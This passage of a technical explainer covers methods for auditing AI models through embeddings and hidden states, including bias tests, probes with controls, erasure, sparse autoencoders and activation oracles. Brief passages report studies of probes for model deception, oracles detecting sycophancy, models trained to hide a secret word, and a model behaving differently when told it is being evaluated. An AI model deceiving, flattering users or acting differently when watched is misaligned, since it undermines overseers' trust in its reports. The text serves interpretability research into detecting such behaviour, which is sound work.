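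They found the same kind of match for three metaphors, such as argument and war, and in two 32-billion-parameter models. But only 2 of 10 pairs of professions, such as medicine and law, passed the test. The analyst also has to specify in advance which items correspond, and the method doesn't show that the model uses the match. Still, a cosine near zero between two groups of words doesn't mean that the model represents them as unrelated.

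### The word embedding association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the best-known test for stereotypes in embeddings. It uses two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of one target word $w$ is its average cosine with $A$ minus its average cosine with $B$:

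$$s(w, A, B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ and $\bar{s}_Y$ are the average associations of the words in $X$ and in $Y$, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the associations across all the words in both sets.

Suppose $A$ contains male terms and $B$ female terms. "Engineer" and "mechanic" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, while "nurse" and "librarian" have −0.04 and −0.08. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06, a difference of 0.14. The standard deviation of all four values is 0.073, so $d$ is 0.14/0.073, or 1.9. By convention, a $d$ of 0.8 or more is large.

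The effect size measures how cleanly the two sets separate, not how large the associations are. If all four associations were 100 times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.9, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. The auditor should therefore also report the raw difference in cosines, here 0.14.

The p-value is calculated by regrouping, much as in the test by Rauba and colleagues. The analyst divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way, and the p-value is the fraction of divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Two words per set allow only six divisions, so even a perfect separation has a p-value of 1 in 6, while eight words per set allow 12,870 divisions.

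Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a table of word vectors computed from 840 billion tokens of web text. Names typical of white Americans were more associated with pleasant words than names typical of Black Americans ($d$ = 1.41), and male names were more associated with careers and less with family than female names ($d$ = 1.81). Across 50 occupations, a word's association with women correlated with the share of women in that job in the US ($r$ = 0.90). An association may therefore reflect society accurately, but a hiring system that acted on it could still discriminate.

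Crowded embeddings can distort the test in either direction. Ono and colleagues ran ten standard versions of it on seven models, before and after whitening the embeddings. After whitening, 12 of the 70 results lost statistical significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 were from tests of racial bias. GPT-2's raw vectors associated weapons with pleasantness more strongly than they did musical instruments ($d$ = −0.87), and whitening reversed this ($d$ = 1.05). The raw result is so implausible that it suggests including a test like this, with an obvious answer, in any audit. If the vectors fail it, there is little reason to trust their result on names.

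### Clusters and two-dimensional maps

Clustering groups vectors by similarity. Unlike the methods so far, it doesn't start from words that the auditor chose, so it can reveal patterns that nobody thought to look for, such as a group of applications in an unusual format. The common k-means method starts with a chosen number of centers, assigns each vector to its nearest center, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It returns the chosen number of clusters even if the data have no natural groups.

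Auditors often display embeddings as a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE or UMAP. t-SNE converts the distances between embeddings into probabilities that one point is a neighbor of another, then arranges the points on the map to reproduce those probabilities as closely as possible. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbors and lays out the resulting network.

A two-dimensional map cannot preserve all the distances between embeddings. In a space with 768 dimensions, 769 points can all be the same distance from one another, but in two dimensions only three can. Both methods prioritize close neighbors, so the sizes of clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable, and either method can break a continuous cloud into separate islands. The map also depends on the random seed and on settings such as the number of neighbors.

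A map is useful for finding a possible cluster, which the auditor should then check in the original space:

1. Cluster the original vectors, not their positions on the map.
2. Compare the distances within clusters with the distances between them.
3. Repeat the clustering with different random seeds and on random halves of the data. Count how often two texts from the same cluster end up together again.
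4. Repeat it on artificial data with the same average and spread but no clusters.
5. Read texts from each cluster, and check whether length, language or formatting explains the grouping.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, show one way to do the second step. They collected 500 groups of Wikipedia passages, where the passages in each group led up to the same ten-word phrase. Within each group, they averaged the vectors' cosine distances (one minus the cosine) from the group's center. They also averaged the distances between the groups' centers. Both averages grew as a Llama model trained, so even closely related passages moved apart. A looser cluster in a newer model therefore does not necessarily mean that the model has stopped representing what the texts have in common.

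### Near-duplicates and drift between versions

Embeddings work well for finding near-duplicates. If a test set contains several slightly different copies of the same résumé, counting each copy as a separate case overstates the audit's evidence. The auditor can list the most similar pairs and read them, but needs a similarity threshold suited to the embeddings. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), the median cosine similarity between arbitrary pairs of research papers was 0.83, so a threshold of 0.8 would have flagged more than half of all pairs. After the researchers subtracted the average embedding, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled the embeddings, the median fell to −0.01.

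Comparing two versions of a model is harder, because further training can move all the vectors. If a new version merely rotated them, every vector would change but the relations among them would not. Jeliński and colleagues therefore describe each sentence $x$ by its cosines with a fixed list of anchor sentences $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

$$r(x) = [\cos(e(x), e(a_1)), \dots, \cos(e(x), e(a_m))]$$

Each version computes its own embeddings $e$ for the sentence and the 1,000 anchors, so the entries of $r(x)$ have the same meaning in both. The researchers then measure whether sentences about a social group are closer to positive sentences, such as "This person is trustworthy", or to negative ones. The difference between the versions shows whether sentences about the group have moved toward the negative ones, but it doesn't show that either version is free of bias.

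### Whether association predicts biased output

A measured association would be most useful to an auditor if it predicted biased decisions, but early evidence was discouraging. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared association tests on word embeddings with bias in systems that used those embeddings. Correlations were positive only in very restricted settings, and some were negative.

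Internal bias and output bias can correlate weakly partly because they are measured on different words or datasets. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison with association tests built from the words in the task data. The correlation became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but remained weak or absent for detecting hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared ($r^2$ = 0.025) when the researchers measured internal bias on a different dataset from output bias. An auditor should therefore use the same names and job titles in both tests.

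*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared two predictors of biased decisions by GPT-4, an association test on embeddings and a task in which the model paired words such as "wedding" and "office" with names such as Julia and Ben. The word-pairing task predicted the decisions better, but the comparison favored it. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI service rather than from GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 also paired the words and made the decision within one prompt, so the pairings could have influenced the decision.

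Even an association that a model expresses in its answers may not affect its decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested eight models from 2025 and 2026 on Chilean surnames. When Gemini 3.6 Flash was required to guess the type of university or school a person had attended, the probability it gave to high-status options was 62 percentage points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. When it scored otherwise identical applicants, the surname made a difference of only 0.01 points. Across the models, the correlation between association and bias in decisions was 0.20. With only eight models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship is still possible. The study also didn't examine embeddings.

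The most favorable evidence comes from comparing versions of the same model. Jeliński and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmless and harmful data, then blended the resulting models to get seven versions of each, from safe to harmful. They measured the shift in hidden-state associations for each social group and the change in biased or toxic output on three benchmarks. The two changes were significantly correlated in 15 of 18 settings, with a maximum strength of 0.84. Two of the three exceptions involved Gemma, the smallest model. The hidden-state test took about three minutes per model, compared with 9 to 156 minutes for the benchmarks.

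However, the researchers created the bias deliberately. More harmful training data would change both the hidden states and the outputs, so bias in the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. A measure of how far the hidden states had moved in any direction also detected the more biased Llama versions fairly well, though less well than the association measure. It is unknown whether the correlation holds for ordinary updates.

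An association in embeddings is therefore a reason to run a name-swap test, which shows whether decisions differ. The test is also worth running when the association is weak, because in the 2024 re-analysis, the pronoun system still showed an accuracy gap of about 0.1 in F1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the association score was zero.

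## Predicting a property from an embedding, and the controls this needs

Association scores depend on word lists that the auditor writes. A probe learns from labeled examples instead, so it can test for properties that no short word list captures, such as whether an answer is a confabulation. Suppose the screening model summarizes each résumé, and some summaries mention jobs the applicant never had. If a probe could predict these errors from the hidden states, the company could send the suspect summaries to a person to check. It is harder to show that the probe also explains something about the model.

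### Building a probe for confabulation

1. Sample summaries from the model and have people mark whether the résumé supports each one.
2. Run each résumé and its summary through the model again, and save the hidden state at the last token at several layers.
3. Divide the examples into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
4. Fit a classifier to the training set at each layer, and keep the layer that does best on the validation set.
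5. Score the test set once.

The usual classifier is logistic regression, which turns a hidden state $h$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{confabulation} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$. The probe is linear because its prediction depends only on how far $h$ extends along the direction $w$. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses a linear probe to detect invented references because the probe's success would support the stronger claim that one direction separates invented references from real ones. It also discards examples until the two classes are equal in size, so that a probe can't score well by always guessing the more common class.

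Most studies report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen confabulation higher than a randomly chosen sound answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

The split in step 3 matters more than the choice of classifier. If one summary of a résumé is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can learn to associate that résumé with errors and recognize it in the test. All summaries of one résumé should therefore go into the same set. Each topic and prompt template should also be kept within one set if the error rate varies between them.

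### Performance on new data

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found such a leak in RAGTruth, a dataset in which people checked model answers on three tasks for confabulations. Llama-2 7B confabulated in 86% of its answers when turning structured data into text, 52% when answering questions and 46% when summarizing. Labeling every data-to-text answer a confabulation and every other answer sound gives an AUC of 0.71. Published detectors that use the model's internal states scored 0.70 to 0.75. The data-to-text prompts contain structured data in JSON format, and a probe could detect those prompts perfectly from the hidden states.

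Their own logistic regression scored 0.80 on the three RAGTruth tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each task separately, so much of the combined score probably came from telling the tasks apart. The same regression scored 0.51 on SQuAD, another question-answering dataset. When they trained it on one RAGTruth task and tested it on another, it scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

Other studies report better transfer. *ICR Probe* (2025) tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, and its AUC stayed at 0.66 or above on datasets it was not trained on. *HACK* (2025) found that linear probes trained on confabulations from one prompt setting also detected those from other settings. The probes in *Grounding Probes* (2026) use the hidden states of a second model that reads the source and the answer, so they don't need the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. Their AUCs were 0.88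 to 0.89. The paper makes no claim about specialized domains such as medicine or law, so a company can't assume that these figures hold for résumé summaries.

A probe can transfer poorly because it relies on whatever separates the classes in its training data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied probes for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions these probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training set. Restricting the probe to a few principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most, brought its performance on new data close to that of a probe trained on that data. Choosing these components without labels from the new data is difficult. When another language model chose them from examples, the method recovered 78% of the possible improvement on one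 dataset and 25% on another.

A probe that detects JSON can still be useful for flagging likely errors, as long as the mix of tasks stays the same, but it gives no evidence that the model represents its own errors. Even if a probe transfers well, several other explanations remain possible, and each needs its own control.

### Random labels

A classifier with enough capacity can learn almost any labeling of its inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. They define selectivity as accuracy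 on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and could memorize nearly all of the random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random units during training, left its selectivity at about 4. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity much more and barely reduced accuracy.

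The random labels must be tied to something the probe might exploit, such as word identity in part-of-speech tagging. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning recovers the right answer. Early states work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control therefore gives every position a fixed random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes have a higher AUC than the second control, by 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

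For the résumé summaries, the auditor could give each employer a random label and train the same probe to predict it. If the probe predicts these labels as well as it predicts confabulation, the original probe may only be detecting employers that the model often gets wrong. Testing on employers left out of training would show whether it is. The auditor could also shuffle the labels completely. A score clearly above 0.5 would then point to a mistake in the analysis, such as choosing the best of 30 layers on the test set.

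Selectivity depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 vs. 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes a word's identity easier to recover. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe ranked worst by selectivity, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite conclusion. Selectivity is therefore a poor basis for ranking probes, though a low value is a reason to investigate one.

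### Meaningless features

Random labels test the probe, but the auditor's scoring method can also produce a misleading result. In *Prediction is not Explanation*, Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) predicted people's ratings of words from the token embeddings of BERT, a language model from 2018. One dataset covers about 530 words, each rated on 62 qualities such as taste and brightness. The predicted and actual ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74, which researchers would normally take as evidence that the embeddings contain this knowledge.

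They then replaced each rating with a meaningless number, the difference in length between the word and the name of the quality. The correlation was still 0.71. They suggest this is because the new numbers produce many tied ranks. Another likely reason is that a quality with a long name gets a large number for almost every word, so a model could do well by ignoring the embeddings and predicting the average for each quality. Predicting averages could also account for part of the 0.74, and a baseline that does only that would show how much.

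The result depends on the measure. When the measure was instead how many of a word's nearest neighbors the predictions preserved, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the length differences 0.30. Random numbers were unpredictable, with a correlation of 0.01.

Shuffled features fell in between. *LLMs Explain't*, a follow-up from the same group (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, 2026), describes the shuffled features' scores as nearly the same as those of the real features, but the published figures don't support that. On the ratings, shuffled features had a correlation of 0.30, against 0.74 for the real ones. On a dataset of features such as "is a bird", they scored 0.10 against 0.25. Predicting that dataset's real features from themselves scored only 0.27, so a low score may reflect the dataset. An auditor should therefore compute the best achievable score before concluding that an embedding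 lacks a property.

Length is also the obvious confounder for the confabulation probe, because a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. The auditor can predict confabulation from length alone, then measure how much the hidden states improve that prediction.

### Word vectors without a model

A probe may also succeed because the words in the text are enough to predict the property. In a prominent study, Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the coordinates of places from Llama-2's hidden states and took this as evidence for "the basic ingredients of a world model". Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with GloVe and similar tables of word vectors, averaging the vectors of the words in each place name. These tables record which words tend to occur together and do no computation on the name.

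| Input to the probe | $R^2$ for latitude | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| True country only | 0.96 | None |

Predictions from word vectors accounted for about half of the variation (an $R^2$ of about 0.5). British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising" were closer to the names of eastern places, and words linked to US universities were closer to the names of western ones, so even words that have nothing to do with maps carry some geographic information.

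Llama-2 did much better, but the last row shows that knowing only the country gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. Most of Llama-2's advantage came from putting places in the right country, and it ordered places within a country only weakly. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent, predictions from every kind of vector were worse than guessing the continent's average location. A random split would have hidden this, because it leaves neighboring towns in the training set.

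Avoiding the obvious words doesn't solve the problem, because a story about grief still uses other words associated with grief. Barenholtz also tested stories about 12 emotions, written by a language model that was told never to name the emotion. Averaged word vectors identified the right emotion for 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with 11% for always choosing the most common one.

Barenholtz argues that decoding alone can't establish that a language model has a world model if much simpler vectors support most of the same decoding, but doesn't conclude that language models lack world models. In the hiring case, the auditor would average the word vectors of each summary and train the same classifier on the averages. Confabulated summaries might use more generic phrases such as "team player". If so, the classifier would do nearly as well on the averages as on the hidden states, and the auditor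 could credit the hidden states only with the difference in performance.

### Networks with random weights

Researchers once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparently active brain regions, because they had deliberately left out a correction for multiple tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes an equivalent for language models, a network with the same architecture but random weights. The auditor trains the same probe on $B$ such networks and calculates

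$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{random networks that score at least as high as the real one}\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The experiments in the paper used 100.

The first predicted whether film reviews were positive from BERT's hidden states. Every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. A random network can do well here because it still gives each word its own vector, from which a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random networks.

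The third experiment again predicted the locations of places, this time using the small model Pythia-160M. Its control kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. Predicting from the token embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which beat guessing with an effect size of about 100. By the final layers, the trained network beat the randomized one with an effect size of about 25. The layers therefore add spatial information, but a comparison with guessing would overstate how much, because it would include the information already in the token embeddings.

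A layer that fails this test may still contain the property, but the probe found no more of it there than a random network would preserve from the same words. For an auditor asking whether the model has detected that its summary is wrong, the relevant measure is how much more the probe finds in the model than in the random network.

Randomizing weights requires no training, but the auditor must run every example through each random network. The paper also lists options that require less computation, including randomizing a single layer and rotating all the hidden states together. Rotation helps little with an ordinary linear probe, which can rotate its own direction to match and score about the same.

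### From present to used

Even if the confabulation probe passes all these controls, that would not show that the model uses the information, for instance to decide when to add "the dates are unclear". The gender probe in the hiring example had the same limitation. To test whether the model uses the information, the auditor can erase it from the hidden states while the model runs and measure how often the model still adds such a warning.

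Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test on BERT. They fit a linear probe, removed its direction from every hidden state, fit a new probe to what remained, and repeated this until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common class. Each removal worked like Karvonen and Marks's edit for race, except that it set the hidden state's component along the direction to zero instead of to a neutral midpoint. The model then continued from the edited states. Because removing any direction can harm performance, they compared the results with those from removing the same number of random directions. The table shows how well BERT predicted words that were not masked in the input. Before any edit, it got 94% right.

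| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT apparently uses parts of speech. A probe could also find the starts of phrases, but erasing that information made no difference. This result applies only to the last layer, since earlier layers may already have used the information. It also depends on the task, since the same erasure slightly lowered BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words, from 57.7% to 56.9%. The figures for grammatical relations are nearly useless, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys almost all the information.

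Many studies remove only the first probe's direction. Jiang (2026) explains in *Refit the Probe* why this fails. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no fact $y$ in two coordinates, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe recovers the fact from the second. If the model also uses the second coordinate, its behavior won't change, and the auditor will wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the fact.

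Jiang trained small networks on two tasks that require keeping track of a sequence, one of which was whether a string contains an odd number of ones. Removing one direction reduced their accuracy above chance by at most 5%. Removing directions repeatedly reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while random removals of the same size reduced it by at most 4%. An auditor can easily check any erasure by fitting a new probe afterwards. If the new probe still works, the experiment doesn't show whether the model needs the property. Karvonen and Marks also neutralized only one direction for race. The hiring gaps shrank, but if they hadn't, that would not have shown that race was irrelevant.

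Repeated removal has limits too. In two pretrained models with 130 and 160 million weights, Jiang removed up to 256 directions, but only 4 of 16 attempts reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. The method also targets only information that a linear probe can find. In one run, the erasure succeeded but the network still solved the task, possibly because the information survived in a nonlinear form.

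Erasure can also remove information that is only correlated with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its output step. This restored its accuracy for parts of speech, so the missing labels could account for the damage there, but it did not restore accuracy for grammatical relations. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) changes the property instead of deleting it. If an auditor changes the hidden states of a sound summary to indicate a confabulation, warnings should become more common, and changing them back should make warnings rarer. General damage is less likely to produce both effects.

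### Edits that open a new route

An edit can also change the output in the predicted direction for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines activation patching, which copies part of a hidden state from one run into another. For example, a hidden state might have two coordinates. The first differs between the runs, but later parts of the network don't use it. The second affects the output but is the same in both runs, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant.

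Suppose the state is $(1, 0)$ in run A and $(-1, 0)$ in run B. Copying A's whole state into B gives $(1, 0)$, and the output stays the same because the second coordinate is still 0. Copying only the part along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ adds $(1, 1)$ to B's state and gives $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, a value it had in neither run. The network was not using the diagonal direction in either run, even though this result makes the direction seem to carry the property.

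A method that searches for the direction with the largest effect can easily find such a diagonal. In a task where the model must identify which of two people receives something, a learned direction in one feed-forward layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, but copying the whole state of that layer increased the preference by 8%.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses that comparison as a general check. It proves that, for small changes, the effects of copying perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of copying the whole. In the example, the other diagonal changes the second coordinate by −1, which cancels the +1. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest of the state pushes the output in the opposite direction, and the larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the property better.

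Such excesses are common when training rewards a large effect. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying one learned direction, just before the output, changed the answer three times as much as replacing the entire review. Training the direction to match the effect of copying the whole state, rather than to have the largest possible effect, removed most of the excess. Other researchers dispute that dormant pathways explain Makelov and colleagues' results. Comparing a direction's effect with the whole state's is useful either way, because copying the whole state involves no training that could create a false effect.

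### An order for the checks

The first two checks below need no access to the model beyond the saved hidden states, and they eliminate many probes. Which checks the auditor needs depends on the claim. An alarm for bad summaries has to pass the second check on the company's own data, and it doesn't matter much if word vectors would work as well. The auditor needs the first five checks to claim that the model computes whether its summary is sound. The last two are for claims that the model acts on that information.

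| Check | What a failure means |
|---|---|
| 1. Predict the label from task type, template or length | The probe may only be detecting the kind of input |
| 2. Test on data from another source | The result holds only for data like the training set |
| 3. Attach random labels to words, templates or positions | The probe can memorize these, so use a smaller probe or hold out whole groups |
| 4. Train the same classifier on averaged word vectors | The wording alone is enough to predict the property |
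| 5. Train the same probe on networks with random weights | The trained layers add nothing that this probe can detect |
| 6. Erase the property, refit the probe and compare with random removal | If the new probe still works, the erasure was incomplete. If behavior changes no more than under random removal, there is no evidence that the model uses the property at that layer |
| 7. Compare any learned edit with copying the whole state | If the edit has the larger effect, the excess may come from how the auditor found it |

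## Translating hidden states into readable concepts and sentences

A probe detects only the property that its training labels define, so an auditor has to suspect a property before testing for it. Four other methods turn hidden states into readable text without labels from the auditor. Their output ranges from single tokens to several paragraphs, and the more expressive methods can also produce more content that the hidden states don't support.

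| Method | Input | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | One hidden state | A probability for each token | Misses whatever no single token expresses |
| Sparse autoencoder | One hidden state | A short list of active features with labels | The label doesn't fit what the feature does |
| Activation oracle | One or more hidden states and a question | An answer | Confident guesses |
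| Natural language autoencoder | One hidden state | A description of several short paragraphs | False details on a roughly correct theme |

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the step that turns a model's final hidden state into token probabilities and applies it to the hidden state after an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \operatorname{softmax}(W_U \operatorname{LN}(h_\ell))$$

For the prompt "The capital of Germany is", an auditor can use the logit lens to look for the layer at which "Berlin" becomes the most probable token. This method needs no training, but early layers may not use the same directions as the last layer, so the tokens it gives there may be meaningless. A variant called the tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer.

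The logit lens outputs only tokens, and it favors those the model might generate next. If a hidden state represents an applicant as overqualified for the job, no single token expresses that well. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) cites a test on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The best technique based on the logit lens found the word only 4% of the time. It reached 52% on another model, which had to decode a hidden instruction in its prompt and follow it. The score may have been higher because words related to the instruction were about to appear in the answer.

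### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from an intermediate code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code has more entries than the hidden state has numbers, but training pushes nearly all of them to zero for any given input. With $x$ for the hidden state, $a$ for the code and $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction, the two steps are

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

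Here $\sigma$ is typically a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A common training objective is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes active entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers call each entry of the code a feature. They use such a long code because they suspect that a model uses overlapping directions to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one concept; for example, a feature for dogs would be active only on text about dogs.

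Nothing in the objective makes the features readable, so they have to be labeled afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common method. A language model reads ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, then writes a label such as "mentions of dogs". Researchers can test the label by using it to predict where the feature will activate in new text. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out, this test can't show whether the label captures what the feature does or only something that usually accompanies it. When Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with answers in an organized tone, one of the top features was labeled "Q/A transition points in educational content".

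Random networks are a useful check on autoencoder features, as they are for probes. The auditor can train a second autoencoder on a randomized copy of the network, label its features in the same way and compare how well the two sets of labels predict activity. Both autoencoders may well have a feature for the word "dog", so a feature that responds to sarcasm in many different wordings would be better evidence of something the model learned, as long as the random network has no equivalent.

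### Comparing the answers of many models

Jiang and colleagues use the features to describe text from any model. They feed each answer to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of 65,536 features are active anywhere in the answer. The method also works for models with closed weights, but the features then describe only those models' answers, not their hidden states.

To find what distinguishes Grok-4, researchers compared its answers to 1,000 chat prompts with those of nine other models. For each feature, they took the share of Grok-4's answers that contained it and subtracted the highest share among the other models. They relabeled the 200 features with the largest differences, and a language model condensed these into at most ten hypotheses. A judge model then checked every answer against each hypothesis.

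Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. In one riddle, the eggs were in a carton, but the question was how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no earlier mention of a basket, answered several possible versions of the question and asked for more context.

Generating hypotheses with language models alone cost two to eight times as much as using the autoencoder, even with relabeling included in the autoencoder's cost, and the differences they found were smaller on average. The autoencoder saved the most money when comparing many models, because it processes each answer once, while a language model has to reread the answers for every comparison. Language models were also less reliable at finding patterns that the researchers had planted in 1,000 texts, such as Croatian text with many emojis. Shuffling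 the texts could make them miss a pattern, even at temperature zero.

The same method can show how a prompt edit changed the outputs even when the auditor has not defined a behavior to look for. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems, with and without a system prompt saying that it was being evaluated. Structured thinking appeared 19 percentage points more often with the prompt. Because the control had no system prompt, part of the change may come from adding any system prompt. A neutral system prompt would be a better control.

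### Activation oracles

An auditor often has a particular question that a feature's fixed label may not answer. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about hidden states. Karvonen and colleagues extended the approach to more varied training data and called the resulting model an activation oracle.

The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains some placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the second layer, the software adds a hidden state $v_i$ from the model under study to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ at each placeholder:

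$$h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,\frac{v_i}{\|v_i\|}$$

This gives the added vector the same length as $h_i$, so the oracle can handle hidden states from different layers. The training data consist of about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about a system prompt that the oracle isn't given, others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest require the oracle to output up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the hidden states. Training an oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one graphics processor.

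On the secret-word models, the oracle found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the logit lens. The oracle had trained only on hidden states from the original Gemma model, so it could not have learned the secret words in training. Across four tests, it matched or beat the best earlier methods that use a model's internals. In three of the four, it also matched or beat the best methods that use only prompts.

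The oracle is not trained to express uncertainty, so it often gives an answer even when it has little evidence. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) found that it performed close to chance at detecting sycophancy, meaning answers that flatter the user. It also could not predict which of two answers the model was about to give (an AUC of 0.55).

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) attributes much of the poor result on sycophancy to how the answers were scored. The oracle tends to say "No" to every question, so its accuracy on one sycophancy task was 50%. But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. Scoring can't explain the failure to predict the model's next answer, because that result was already measured by AUC.

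The oracle may also need more than one hidden state. When Bauer and colleagues asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last hidden state and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B scored below 2.10 when it answered the same question from the full text.

Asking the oracle repeatedly and keeping only answers that agree filters out many guesses. On one version of the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues asked ten times per case and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and 94.3% of those answers were right. However, if the question suggests an answer, the oracle may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

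### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like a sparse autoencoder, except that its code is English text. It explains a model's activations without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

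An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the hidden state. With $h$ for the hidden state, $z$ for a description that the verbalizer $V$ writes and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimizes the average squared error:

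$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\,\|h - R(z)\|^2$$

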